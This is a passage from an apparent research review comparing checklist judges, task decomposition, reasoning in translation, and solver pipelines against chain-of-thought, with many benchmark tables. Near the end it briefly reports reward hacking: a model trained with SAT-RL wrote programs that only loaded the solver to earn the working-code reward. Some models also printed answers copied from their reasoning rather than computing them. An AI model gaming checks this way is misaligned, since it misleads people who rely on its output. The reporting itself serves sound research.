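In a looser design, the model works through a list and then decides on a verdict. This resembles chain-of-thought decomposition because the model can still consider the whole answer and doesn't have to follow a formula to reach the verdict.

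Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, compared this design with free-form chain-of-thought for eight models. The model either gave its reasons and then its judgment, or marked each checklist item "yes", "no" or "not applicable" before judging. GPT-4o wrote the checklists in six ways.

When picking the better of two responses, six of the eight models did worst with no checklist, out of seven options. The test contained 885 pairs, and human annotators agreed on more than 90% of them. Some pairs were designed to mislead a judge, for instance with a polished response that does not follow the instruction. A checklist may help a model check responses against the instruction.

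On InFoBench, where the models scored single outputs from 1 to 5, the benefit of checklists was less consistent. Using no checklist was never the worst option, and no method of writing checklists was best for every model. Furuhashi and colleagues also tried using a checklist only when a model's repeated judgments disagreed. This significantly improved pairwise comparisons in 20 of 48 combinations of model and checklist type, but did not significantly improve scoring in any of them.

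They then removed items one at a time to see which ones helped a small judge model, Qwen2.5-7B. In checklists that had lowered the judge's agreement with human scores, about 40% of items were harmful, meaning that agreement rose without them. Yet on manual review, more than 85% of a sample of harmful items seemed usable, and most of the usable ones overlapped with criteria that people had written.

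Requiring a model to plan its evaluation in a fixed form can also lower accuracy. Saha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained Llama 3.1 70B to write an evaluation plan, follow it and choose between two responses. On RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning, accuracy was 83.9% when the plan had to be a list of criteria, 84.8% when it had to be a list of verification questions and 86.8% when the model could choose any form. A version trained to give only a verdict scored 86.2%, so a list of criteria was worse than no written reasoning. RewardBench includes maths and code, where one response is objectively right, so the differences may not be the same for essays.

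Gunjal and colleagues provide stronger evidence for using criteria. Their judges rated two answers to a medical question, one approved by a practitioner and one that the researchers had altered. Giving the judge a rubric written for that question made it more likely to rate the approved answer higher. Judges of every size tested improved, and the smallest improved most. The judge read the whole rubric but gave a single rating from 1 to 10.

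They also used such ratings to train a 7-billion-parameter model, then tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded using doctors' criteria. The model scored 23.9% when trained on plain ratings, 31.7% on ratings made with a reference answer, and 35.9% on ratings made with a rubric based on that answer. The rubric therefore helped more than the reference answer alone, although a test graded by criteria may favour a model trained on criteria.

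Gunjal and colleagues found in their main experiments that letting the judge combine the criteria worked better overall than a weighted sum, which they say "can be brittle". A generic list, with items such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each question because it left out requirements specific to each question.

### When the criteria define the label

Splitting a judgment into parts works best when the parts define the label rather than just correlate with it. If a platform's policy defines hate speech as offensive language aimed at a group, a moderator who correctly judges whether a post is offensive and whether it targets a group has also determined whether it is hate speech. Good essays, by contrast, tend to have clear theses and accurate evidence, but these qualities do not define a good essay.

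In *TOKEN*, AlKhamissi, Ladhak and colleagues (2022) tested the first kind of case. They trained BART, a language model far smaller than current chatbots, on a few examples to detect hate speech. One version answered yes or no directly. The other first stated whether the post was offensive, whether it targeted a group or an individual, and which group it targeted. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged posts that are hate speech with the share of hate speech that the model flags.

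| Training examples | Direct answer | Subtasks first |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 45.3 | 58.9 |
| 128 | 60.1 | 70.3 |
| 512 | 70.3 | 70.7 |
| 1,024 | 74.0 | 72.8 |

The subtasks helped greatly when examples were scarce, but the advantage disappeared by 512 examples. With enough data, the model could apparently learn the definition without writing out its parts.

The test suits decomposition unusually well because the subtasks match how the labels were made. The dataset had no hate-speech labels, so AlKhamissi and colleagues marked a post as hate speech if annotators had called it offensive and named a target group. But with little training data, the decomposed models also did significantly better on two other datasets that had their own hate-speech labels.

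When the model also had to take the more interpretive step of writing out the stereotype that a post implied, its F1 score with 64 examples fell from 70.9 to 65.5. The direct version included no written reasoning, so the experiment does not compare subtasks with free-form chain-of-thought.

*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) shows that the choice of parts can matter more than whether a judge uses parts. Judges had to label each answer as fully supported, partly supported or not supported by a reference text. An answer that left out something in the reference counted as only partly supported. The table gives accuracy on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with several correct answers.

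| Judge | Overall judgment | Check each claim in the answer | Check each claim in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.0% | 77.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.0% | 71.5% | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.0% | 56.5% | 93.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 69.8% | 55.0% | 86.8% |

Checking the claims in the answer lowered accuracy by 7 to 16 points, because an incomplete answer can consist entirely of true claims. GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the partly supported answers this way. Going through the reference instead shows what the answer leaves out, and raised accuracy by 12 to 21 points over an overall judgment.

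On TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers contradict the reference, checking an answer claim by claim was 0.5 to 3.3 points more accurate than judging the answer as a whole. A contradiction lies in a particular claim, so checking each claim can find it.

None of these designs forced the verdict to follow from the claims. Each judge did everything in one call, and the requested output put the verdict before the list of claims, so the model may have chosen a verdict before listing the claims.

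### Structured reasoning in translation

Even free-form reasoning can lower quality in translation, where many answers are acceptable. In *Unlocking Reasoning Capability on Machine Translation in Large Language Models*, Rajaee, Vincent and colleagues (2026) had four models translate from English into nine languages with and without reasoning first. They scored the translations with XCOMET-XL, an automatic quality measure.

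| Model | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 80.1 | 80.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.6 | 79.9 |
| Command-A-Reasoning | 77.3 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.9 | 78.7 |

The models mostly went through the text segment by segment and rarely tried an alternative or returned to an earlier choice. All four models date from 2025, so newer ones may reason differently about translation.

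Rajaee and colleagues then trained Command-A-Reasoning on a fixed sequence closer to how a human translator works: write a draft, correct its meaning, make it more fluent and produce a final version. This raised the score from 77.3 to 82.0. Training on the same final translations reached 81.5 without reasoning and 81.6 with generic reasoning. Good example translations therefore account for most of the improvement, and the structure for about half a point. With final translations from a weaker model, the structure raised the score by more, from 78.1 to 79.1.

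The researchers had kept only examples in which revision clearly improved the draft, fewer than a tenth of the total, so the model was trained on cases where the steps worked best. The sequence fixes the order of the work, but it also differs from a constrained pipeline because the model always has access to the source text and its earlier drafts and can change anything in the final version.

A model can still translate very well with reasoning switched on. Slator's *Study Finds Generic Reasoning Can Hurt AI Translation* notes that Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first for most language pairs in a major 2025 translation competition in this mode, though this doesn't show that reasoning helped.

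Structured steps can also supply knowledge that a model lacks. *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026) gave models partly completed grammatical analyses of sentences in languages with little training data. Most models translated better with these analyses, by up to 5.57 points on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. When a model filled in the blanks incorrectly, its translation tended to be worse.

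It is less clear that models depend on the reasoning they write for themselves. Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?*, found errors in models' reasoning about translations and corrected them. Small corrections had little effect on translation quality, and even stronger ones had mixed effects. This suggests that the stated reasoning often did not determine the translation.

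### What agreement can measure

None of these experiments used selection-inference or a solver, so they do not measure the accuracy gap for those designs on judgment tasks. They also do not cover moral judgment or creative writing. A solver could grade an essay only if someone had written a rule for what makes an essay good, and that rule would have the same weaknesses as a list of criteria. Selection-inference could quote the relevant sentences but would need a similar rule to turn them into a grade.

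Any such experiment is also limited in what it can show, because its "correct" answers are human judgments. In the InFoBench experiment, GPT-4o's overall scores agreed with the human ones at a τ of 0.792 when all three experts had given the same score, 0.559 when two had, and 0.220 when all three differed, as they did on about a fifth of the outputs. The low agreement on those outputs may be due more to the experts' disagreement than to the model's errors.

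*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), which covers student answers in medicine and economics, reports that human graders agreed more on overall performance than on individual criteria. In economics, their agreement was at least tentatively acceptable for only five of 31 criteria. The paper also notes that if a model graded more accurately than people, its agreement with them would fall.

Changing the labelling standard can reverse which method looks better. Zhang relabelled 60 of the answers by hand and was more lenient about omissions. One answer gave the date on which the states ratified the Thirteenth Amendment, while the reference also covered its passage through Congress. Zhang changed that answer's label from "partly supported" to "supported". GPT-4.1's verdicts matched 56 of the original labels when it checked the reference's claims and 49 when it checked the answer's claims.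 The same verdicts matched 51 and 54 of Zhang's labels, respectively.

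## How much of the loss comes from the task and how much from the model

The accuracy loss of constrained pipelines on commonsense questions has two main explanations. The tasks may not suit fixed steps, because they leave premises unstated or use words without precise meanings. Or the models may have been bad at the steps, as Codex was at writing Datalog for Faithful CoT. Both explanations can be true, but they lead to different predictions.

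| What changes | If the task causes the loss | If the model causes the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The model improves | The gap on commonsense questions remains | The gap shrinks |
| The formal language changes | Accuracy stays about the same | Accuracy changes, because models know some languages better than others |
| The task needs no commonsense | The gap disappears | Models that are bad at the steps still have a gap |

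If the accuracy gap between constrained pipelines and free-form chain-of-thought stayed the same as models improved, it would still be unclear whether the loss came from the task or the model, because free-form chain-of-thought improves with the models too. Closed problems give a clearer test. They include every fact needed to solve them, so missing commonsense cannot explain a loss there.

### Strong and weak models on closed logic problems

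*Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models* (Wang, Seggoju and Paschke, 2026) compared chain-of-thought with formal translation on three sets of closed problems. The chain-of-thought prompt told the model to think step by step. The translation prompt included three worked examples, and the model wrote formulas that ordinary software converted into the solver's language. Neither method used retries or voting, and the system guessed at random when the formulas were invalid.

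The table gives the accuracy gap in percentage points, so a negative number means that the solver did better.

| Model | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA | Logical Deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −0.1 | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.3 | 0.0 | +1.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −1.7 | 0.0 | +0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.2 | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | −4.8 | −2.0 | −9.7 |
| Gemma3-27B | −8.3 | +9.2 | +8.3 |
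| GPT-5-nano | +53.8 | +40.6 | +24.0 |

The first four models scored at least 96% with either method, so the choice of method hardly matters for them. GPT-5-nano, a small version of GPT-5, also solved at least 98% of the problems with chain-of-thought, but its accuracy was 24 to 54 percentage points lower with the solver. The problems contained every fact it needed, so the loss must come from how it wrote the formulas.

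Many of the model's formulas were probably invalid. With the solver, it scored 45.0% on ProofWriter and 59.0% on PrOntoQA. If the formulas that ran were almost always right and random guesses replaced the rest, both scores imply that only about 18% ran. The smallest versions of DeepSeek-R1 failed even more completely. They kept trying to solve the problems in ordinary language when the prompt asked for formulas, so the solver could run almost nothing they wrote.

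These results also show how much chain-of-thought has improved. In 2023, Logic-LM with GPT-4 scored 11.6 points higher than chain-of-thought on ProofWriter and 12.4 points higher on Logical Deduction, although Logic-LM could revise its formulas after an error and the newer pipeline could not.

### Longer derivations

ProofWriter and PrOntoQA problems need at most five steps. To test longer proofs, Wang and colleagues generated problems that need up to 17 steps. They apparently tested GPT-5, the model in their error analysis. Each row below covers 300 problems. The last two columns leave out problems whose correct answer is "undetermined".

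| Steps needed | Chain-of-thought | Solver | Chain-of-thought, true/false answers | Solver, true/false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 95.3% | 96.0% | 93% | 94% |
| 3–5 | 90.0% | 90.7% | 83% | 85% |
| 6–9 | 78.7% | 84.0% | 67% | 75% |
| 10–13 | 66.7% | 75.0% | 51% | 63% |
| 14–17 | 59.3% | 73.7% | 36% | 57% |

On the longest problems, the solver pipeline keeps 76.7% of the accuracy it had on the shortest ones, and chain-of-thought keeps 62.2%. The 14-point difference at that length is almost four standard errors. On problems of up to five steps, the two methods perform almost equally well.

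The solver does not make more mistakes on longer proofs, so the pipeline's drop in accuracy must come from translation. Wang and colleagues attribute it to formulas that define a predicate inconsistently or apply a rule to the wrong thing. If the translation loses even one step of a proof, the solver can label a provable statement "undetermined", which would explain why the pipeline still gets 98% of the undetermined problems right at the greatest depth.

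A small difference in the success rate per step is enough to produce these results. If we assume that every step must succeed and that errors are independent, the solver column for true/false answers fits a success rate of about 96% per step at every depth. The rate for chain-of-thought is about 95% on short problems and just under 94% on the longest. Language-model judges classed 76% of a sample of chain-of-thought errors as faulty reasoning and 18% as invented facts. The rest were empty or incoherent and appeared only on problems with more than five steps.

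The test may favour either method. The researchers generated the problems from logical formulas, which suits a solver, so they call its advantage an upper bound. But they discarded problems where a language model's direct answer disagreed with the official one, which probably removed some that chain-of-thought would have got wrong.

### Scheduling and other constraint problems

*Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) follows up an earlier result from the same group, in which six models tried to solve real-life constraint problems on four benchmarks, either directly or by writing a program. In one type of problem, a visitor to San Francisco wants to meet as many friends as possible, given where each friend will be, for how long, and the travel times. Writing a program did worse than solving the problem directly in 15 of the 24 combinations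 of model and benchmark.

That majority is modest. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 31% of the time, even treating the combinations as independent. The result is better evidence that programs have no general advantage on these problems than that they are worse. The programs often left out constraints or contained faulty logic. Their accuracy also fell steeply on larger problems, as did that of direct answers, even though a solver should help most there because it takes over the search.

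In the follow-up, the researchers checked whether three newer models did the solver's job in the reasoning they wrote before their programs. For example, a model that has to write a program to seat Ann to the left of Bob may first work out who sits where. Such passages appeared in 85% of 2,000 attempts and took up 24% of the reasoning, so the models were already using free-form reasoning to solve problems they were supposed to hand over to the solver.

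Most programs then recomputed the answer from the constraints, but 163 of the 1,791 programs that ran (9%) took some or all of it from the reasoning. Of these, 47 just printed an answer without computing it. When the reasoning was wrong, none of the 19 programs of this kind was correct, compared with 32% of the 84 that did their own search. When the reasoning was right, every type of program was correct at least 93% of the time, so checking only the output would not show which programs had solved anything themselves.

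This weakens the case for using a solver to make reasoning faithful, because the answer may come from the free-form reasoning that the pipeline was meant to replace. Amonkar and colleagues largely prevented this on two types of scheduling problem by replacing every name, time and duration with a placeholder and giving the real values only to the finished program. This cut solver-like reasoning by 97%. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points, which is within the margin of error.

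Placeholders constrain the model more tightly than an ordinary translation prompt, but they do not reduce accuracy on these problems. The method would not work for "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", because the question contains no dates to hide and the model has to supply them.

Some of the remaining failures were unrelated to the problems. Most of the programs that produced no output were Z3 programs from Qwen3.8-27B that called functions Z3 doesn't have.

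### Changing the formal language

If models are bad at the steps because they have seen little of a language, changing the language should change the results. Beiser, Penz and Musliu (2025) tested this in *Intermediate Languages Matter* with seven models on ProofWriter and PrOntoQA. They used eight prompt styles for each language and marked a program wrong if it did not run.

| Formal language | Average accuracy |
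|---|---|
| Pyke, a rule language for Python | 45.8% |
| Answer set programming | 53.9% |
| First-order logic in the notation of NLTK, a Python library | 60.4% |
| First-order logic in textbook notation | 65.3% |

Accuracy with Pyke and with textbook logic differs by almost 20 points on the same questions with the same models. The last two rows use the same logic and prover, since software converts textbook notation into NLTK's. The five-point difference between them is a little over one standard error, so it may be due to chance.

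The best language also depends on the model. Llama-8B averaged 6.8% with answer set programming and 54.9% with NLTK notation. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, did best with answer set programming, at 88.8%, and its worst language was only 11.5 points lower. Beiser and colleagues suspect that the differences reflect how much of each language was in the training data, but they did not test this. Some errors suggest unfamiliarity, such as when models combined answer set programming's two kinds of negation in an order that the language forbids.

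DeepSeek-R1's results also show how easily a test's token limit can create a loss. The model averaged 21.1% in textbook logic when a limit of 2,048 tokens per response cut off its responses, and 85.5% when the limit was ten times as high.

Even the wording of the example in the prompt can decide which method looks better. Beiser and Penz (2025), in *Making LLMs Reason?*, had GPT-4o-mini translate 500 PrOntoQA problems into answer set programs, with four versions of the same worked example:

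- With abstract names such as `p1` and `p2` for the predicates, accuracy was 42.4%.
- With names taken from the problem, such as `wumpus`, it was 70.4%.
- With the program also marked as code, it was 81.2%.
- With comments giving the original sentences as well, it was 95.6%.

Chain-of-thought scored 72.8%, so the accuracy gap ranges from +30.4 to −22.8 points. The names don't affect the solver, and "wumpus" is an invented word that gives the model no information about the world. It probably helps the model match each formula to its sentence. On ProofWriter, the comments raised accuracy from 53.8% to 69.8%. Chain-of-thought scored 19.0% there, far below the 33% expected from guessing, so it is not a useful baseline.

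*Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) points out that a pipeline's score can reflect the solver, the model's fluency in the language, or a checker that accepts wrong solutions, so the score alone is weak evidence about the task.

### Reasoning models and inductive tasks

*Do Large Language Models Excel in Complex Logical Reasoning with Formal Language?* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covered a wider range of tasks. It tested ten models on 66 sets of problems, to be answered in text, Python or Z3, or with a Python library for constraint problems. Models could revise their programs up to three times. The last two rows of the table show the effect of training.

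| Model | Text | Python | Z3 | Constraint library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.7% | 64.0% | 54.5% | 53.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 63.4% | 54.0% | 42.5% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.3% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general training | 49.7% | 40.0% | 27.1% | 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with formal examples added | 52.7% | 44.0% | 34.8% | 37.0% |

GPT-4o lost 12.2 points of accuracy when it used Z3 instead of text. About 13% of its Z3 programs did not run. If it had answered the questions where its program failed in text, at its average accuracy, the loss would have been about four points.

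Nine of the ten models generally did best in text. The exception was QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, which performed well in every format. Such training alone was not enough, since a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model did worse with the constraint library than ordinary models of similar size.

Inductive tasks, which require inferring a rule from examples, were difficult for all the models in any format. Suppose a text says that Lily is a swan, Lily is white and Greg is a swan, then asks for Greg's colour. The expected answer is white, but a solver cannot derive it from these facts. The model has to guess the rule that swans are white and write it into the program. Formal translation therefore helps little, because it leaves the hard part to the model. The models also did poorly when they answered in text, so the programs cannot be the main cause of the failures.

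Jiang and colleagues also compared formats task by task for GPT-4o. Text was best for picking the funniest caption for a cartoon, recognising sarcasm and solving puzzles about unfamiliar languages. Python was best for sorting words and closing brackets, and Z3 for judging whether formal arguments are valid. This pattern fits the view that some tasks are hard to reduce to fixed steps, but the tasks differ in many other ways that could also explain it. Text was also best on grade-school maths, where earlier studies had found programs better.

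### Training models for the steps

Training tests more directly whether the model causes the loss, because it changes the model but not the task. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o write solutions in all four formats, kept those that ran and gave the right answer, and added about 28,000 of them to the training data of a small Qwen model. The gap between the Qwen model's accuracy in text and its accuracy with the constraint library fell from 29.7 points to 15.7.

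The small model improved at more than syntax. The share of its constraint programs that ran rose from 52.2% to 68.1%, and accuracy on those that ran rose from about 38% to 54%. Some of the training examples came from the training portions of the benchmarks used to test it, so the gains may be smaller on unfamiliar tasks. The skill did not always transfer between languages. In a separate experiment, training on the constraint library alone raised accuracy with that library by 28.1 points but lowered accuracy in Python by 15.8 points.

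Sun and Meel's *SAT-RL* (2026) reports a larger improvement with a newer model. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to use solvers on SAT-Bench, a set of puzzles about whether a list of conditions can all be true at once. The model's accuracy rose from 14.1% to 97.2%, above Claude Sonnet 5 (93.0%) and GPT-5.6 Luna (92.0%), two proprietary models without this training.

The starting score exaggerates the improvement, because fewer than 20% of the untrained model's responses had an answer in the required format. The same model trained to use code in general is a better baseline, and it reached 83.5%. Solver training also raised accuracy on Enigmata, a collection of 36 puzzle types, from 33.9% to 59.9%, compared with 47.9% for general code training. Claude Sonnet 5 scored higher, at 72.5%. Sun and Meel did not train a version to reason without tools, so their results do not show the accuracy gap between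 that approach and using a solver.

Part of the training reward was for writing a formula logically equivalent to the one behind the puzzle. Without this part, accuracy fell to 91.2%, and only 80.6% of the formulas were equivalent. The model sometimes wrote a program that only loaded the solver and printed a message, which was enough to earn the reward for working code.

This kind of training needs a correct formula to compare with. SAT-Bench has one for every puzzle because its creators generated the puzzles from formulas. StrategyQA questions come with human-written steps but no official formula, and a question about what counts as reasonable may have no single correct one. Sun and Meel leave open-ended reasoning to future work.

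### What the model does not explain

The results on closed problems fit well with the explanation that the loss comes from the model. Accuracy gaps appear even when no commonsense knowledge is missing, vary with the formal language, and almost disappear with strong models. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) identifies poor translation as the bottleneck in many solver pipelines.

A model's skill at translating problems into formal language doesn't fully explain the loss, because the same model can gain accuracy from a solver on one task and lose it on another. In Ganguly and colleagues' experiments, the solver made Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite more accurate on ProofWriter but much less accurate on StrategyQA, even though the formal language was the same and all its StrategyQA programs ran. On StrategyQA, the model had to supply the facts and choose the relations itself, whereas ProofWriter states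 both in simple, repetitive sentences.

The loss on commonsense questions also depends on the model. On the same StrategyQA questions, DeepSeek R1 lost much less accuracy than Flash Lite, and o3-mini lost none. The loss therefore can't be divided into fixed shares for the task and the model. Questions that leave more unsaid are harder to translate, and a weak translator loses more on them. ARGOS shows the same interaction in a gain rather than a loss, since its lead over voting on QuAIL and FOLIO shrank when it used a larger model.

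However, better models have not clearly reduced the accuracy loss from isolating subquestions. The loss was about four points for a model from 2023 and about the same for GPT-5.1, though the two models were tested on different questions. Even a stronger model cannot use context that the pipeline withholds, so the loss seems to come from the constraint more than from the commonsense task or a lack of model skill.

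Separating the causes properly would require an experiment that supplies the missing premises for a random half of one set of commonsense questions, then tests several models on the whole set in several formal languages, with chain-of-thought for comparison. None of the studies above does this.

### Which task features matter

Some features that might make a task suitable for fixed steps have better evidence than others. The controlled comparisons in the table change the feature while keeping the system and the type of question the same. Comparisons across datasets may also reflect other differences between the datasets.

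| Task feature | Effect on constrained pipelines | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| All facts supplied | Helps: FAME scored 24.4 points lower when it had to find the facts itself | Controlled comparison of the pipeline's accuracy, but not of its gap with chain-of-thought |
| Sharp predicates | Should help, because a solver needs a cut-off for each vague word | Only an argument |
| Long derivation, with a solver | Helps relative to chain-of-thought: Wang and colleagues found that the solver's lead grew from 0.7 to 14.3 points | Controlled comparison, on generated problems |
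| Long derivation, with a model answering each step | Reduces the benefit: Shin and colleagues' gain over one-pass answers fell from 20.3 points at two steps to 5.6 at four | Comparison across sets of questions |
| One right answer | Probably helps: Jiang and colleagues found programs better for sorting and formal arguments, and text better for humour | Comparison across datasets, and even the humour questions had an official answer |
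| Separable subquestions | Probably helps: isolation cost GPT-5.1 0.8 points on Bamboogle and 8.2 on MuSiQue, compared with shared subquestions | Comparison across datasets |
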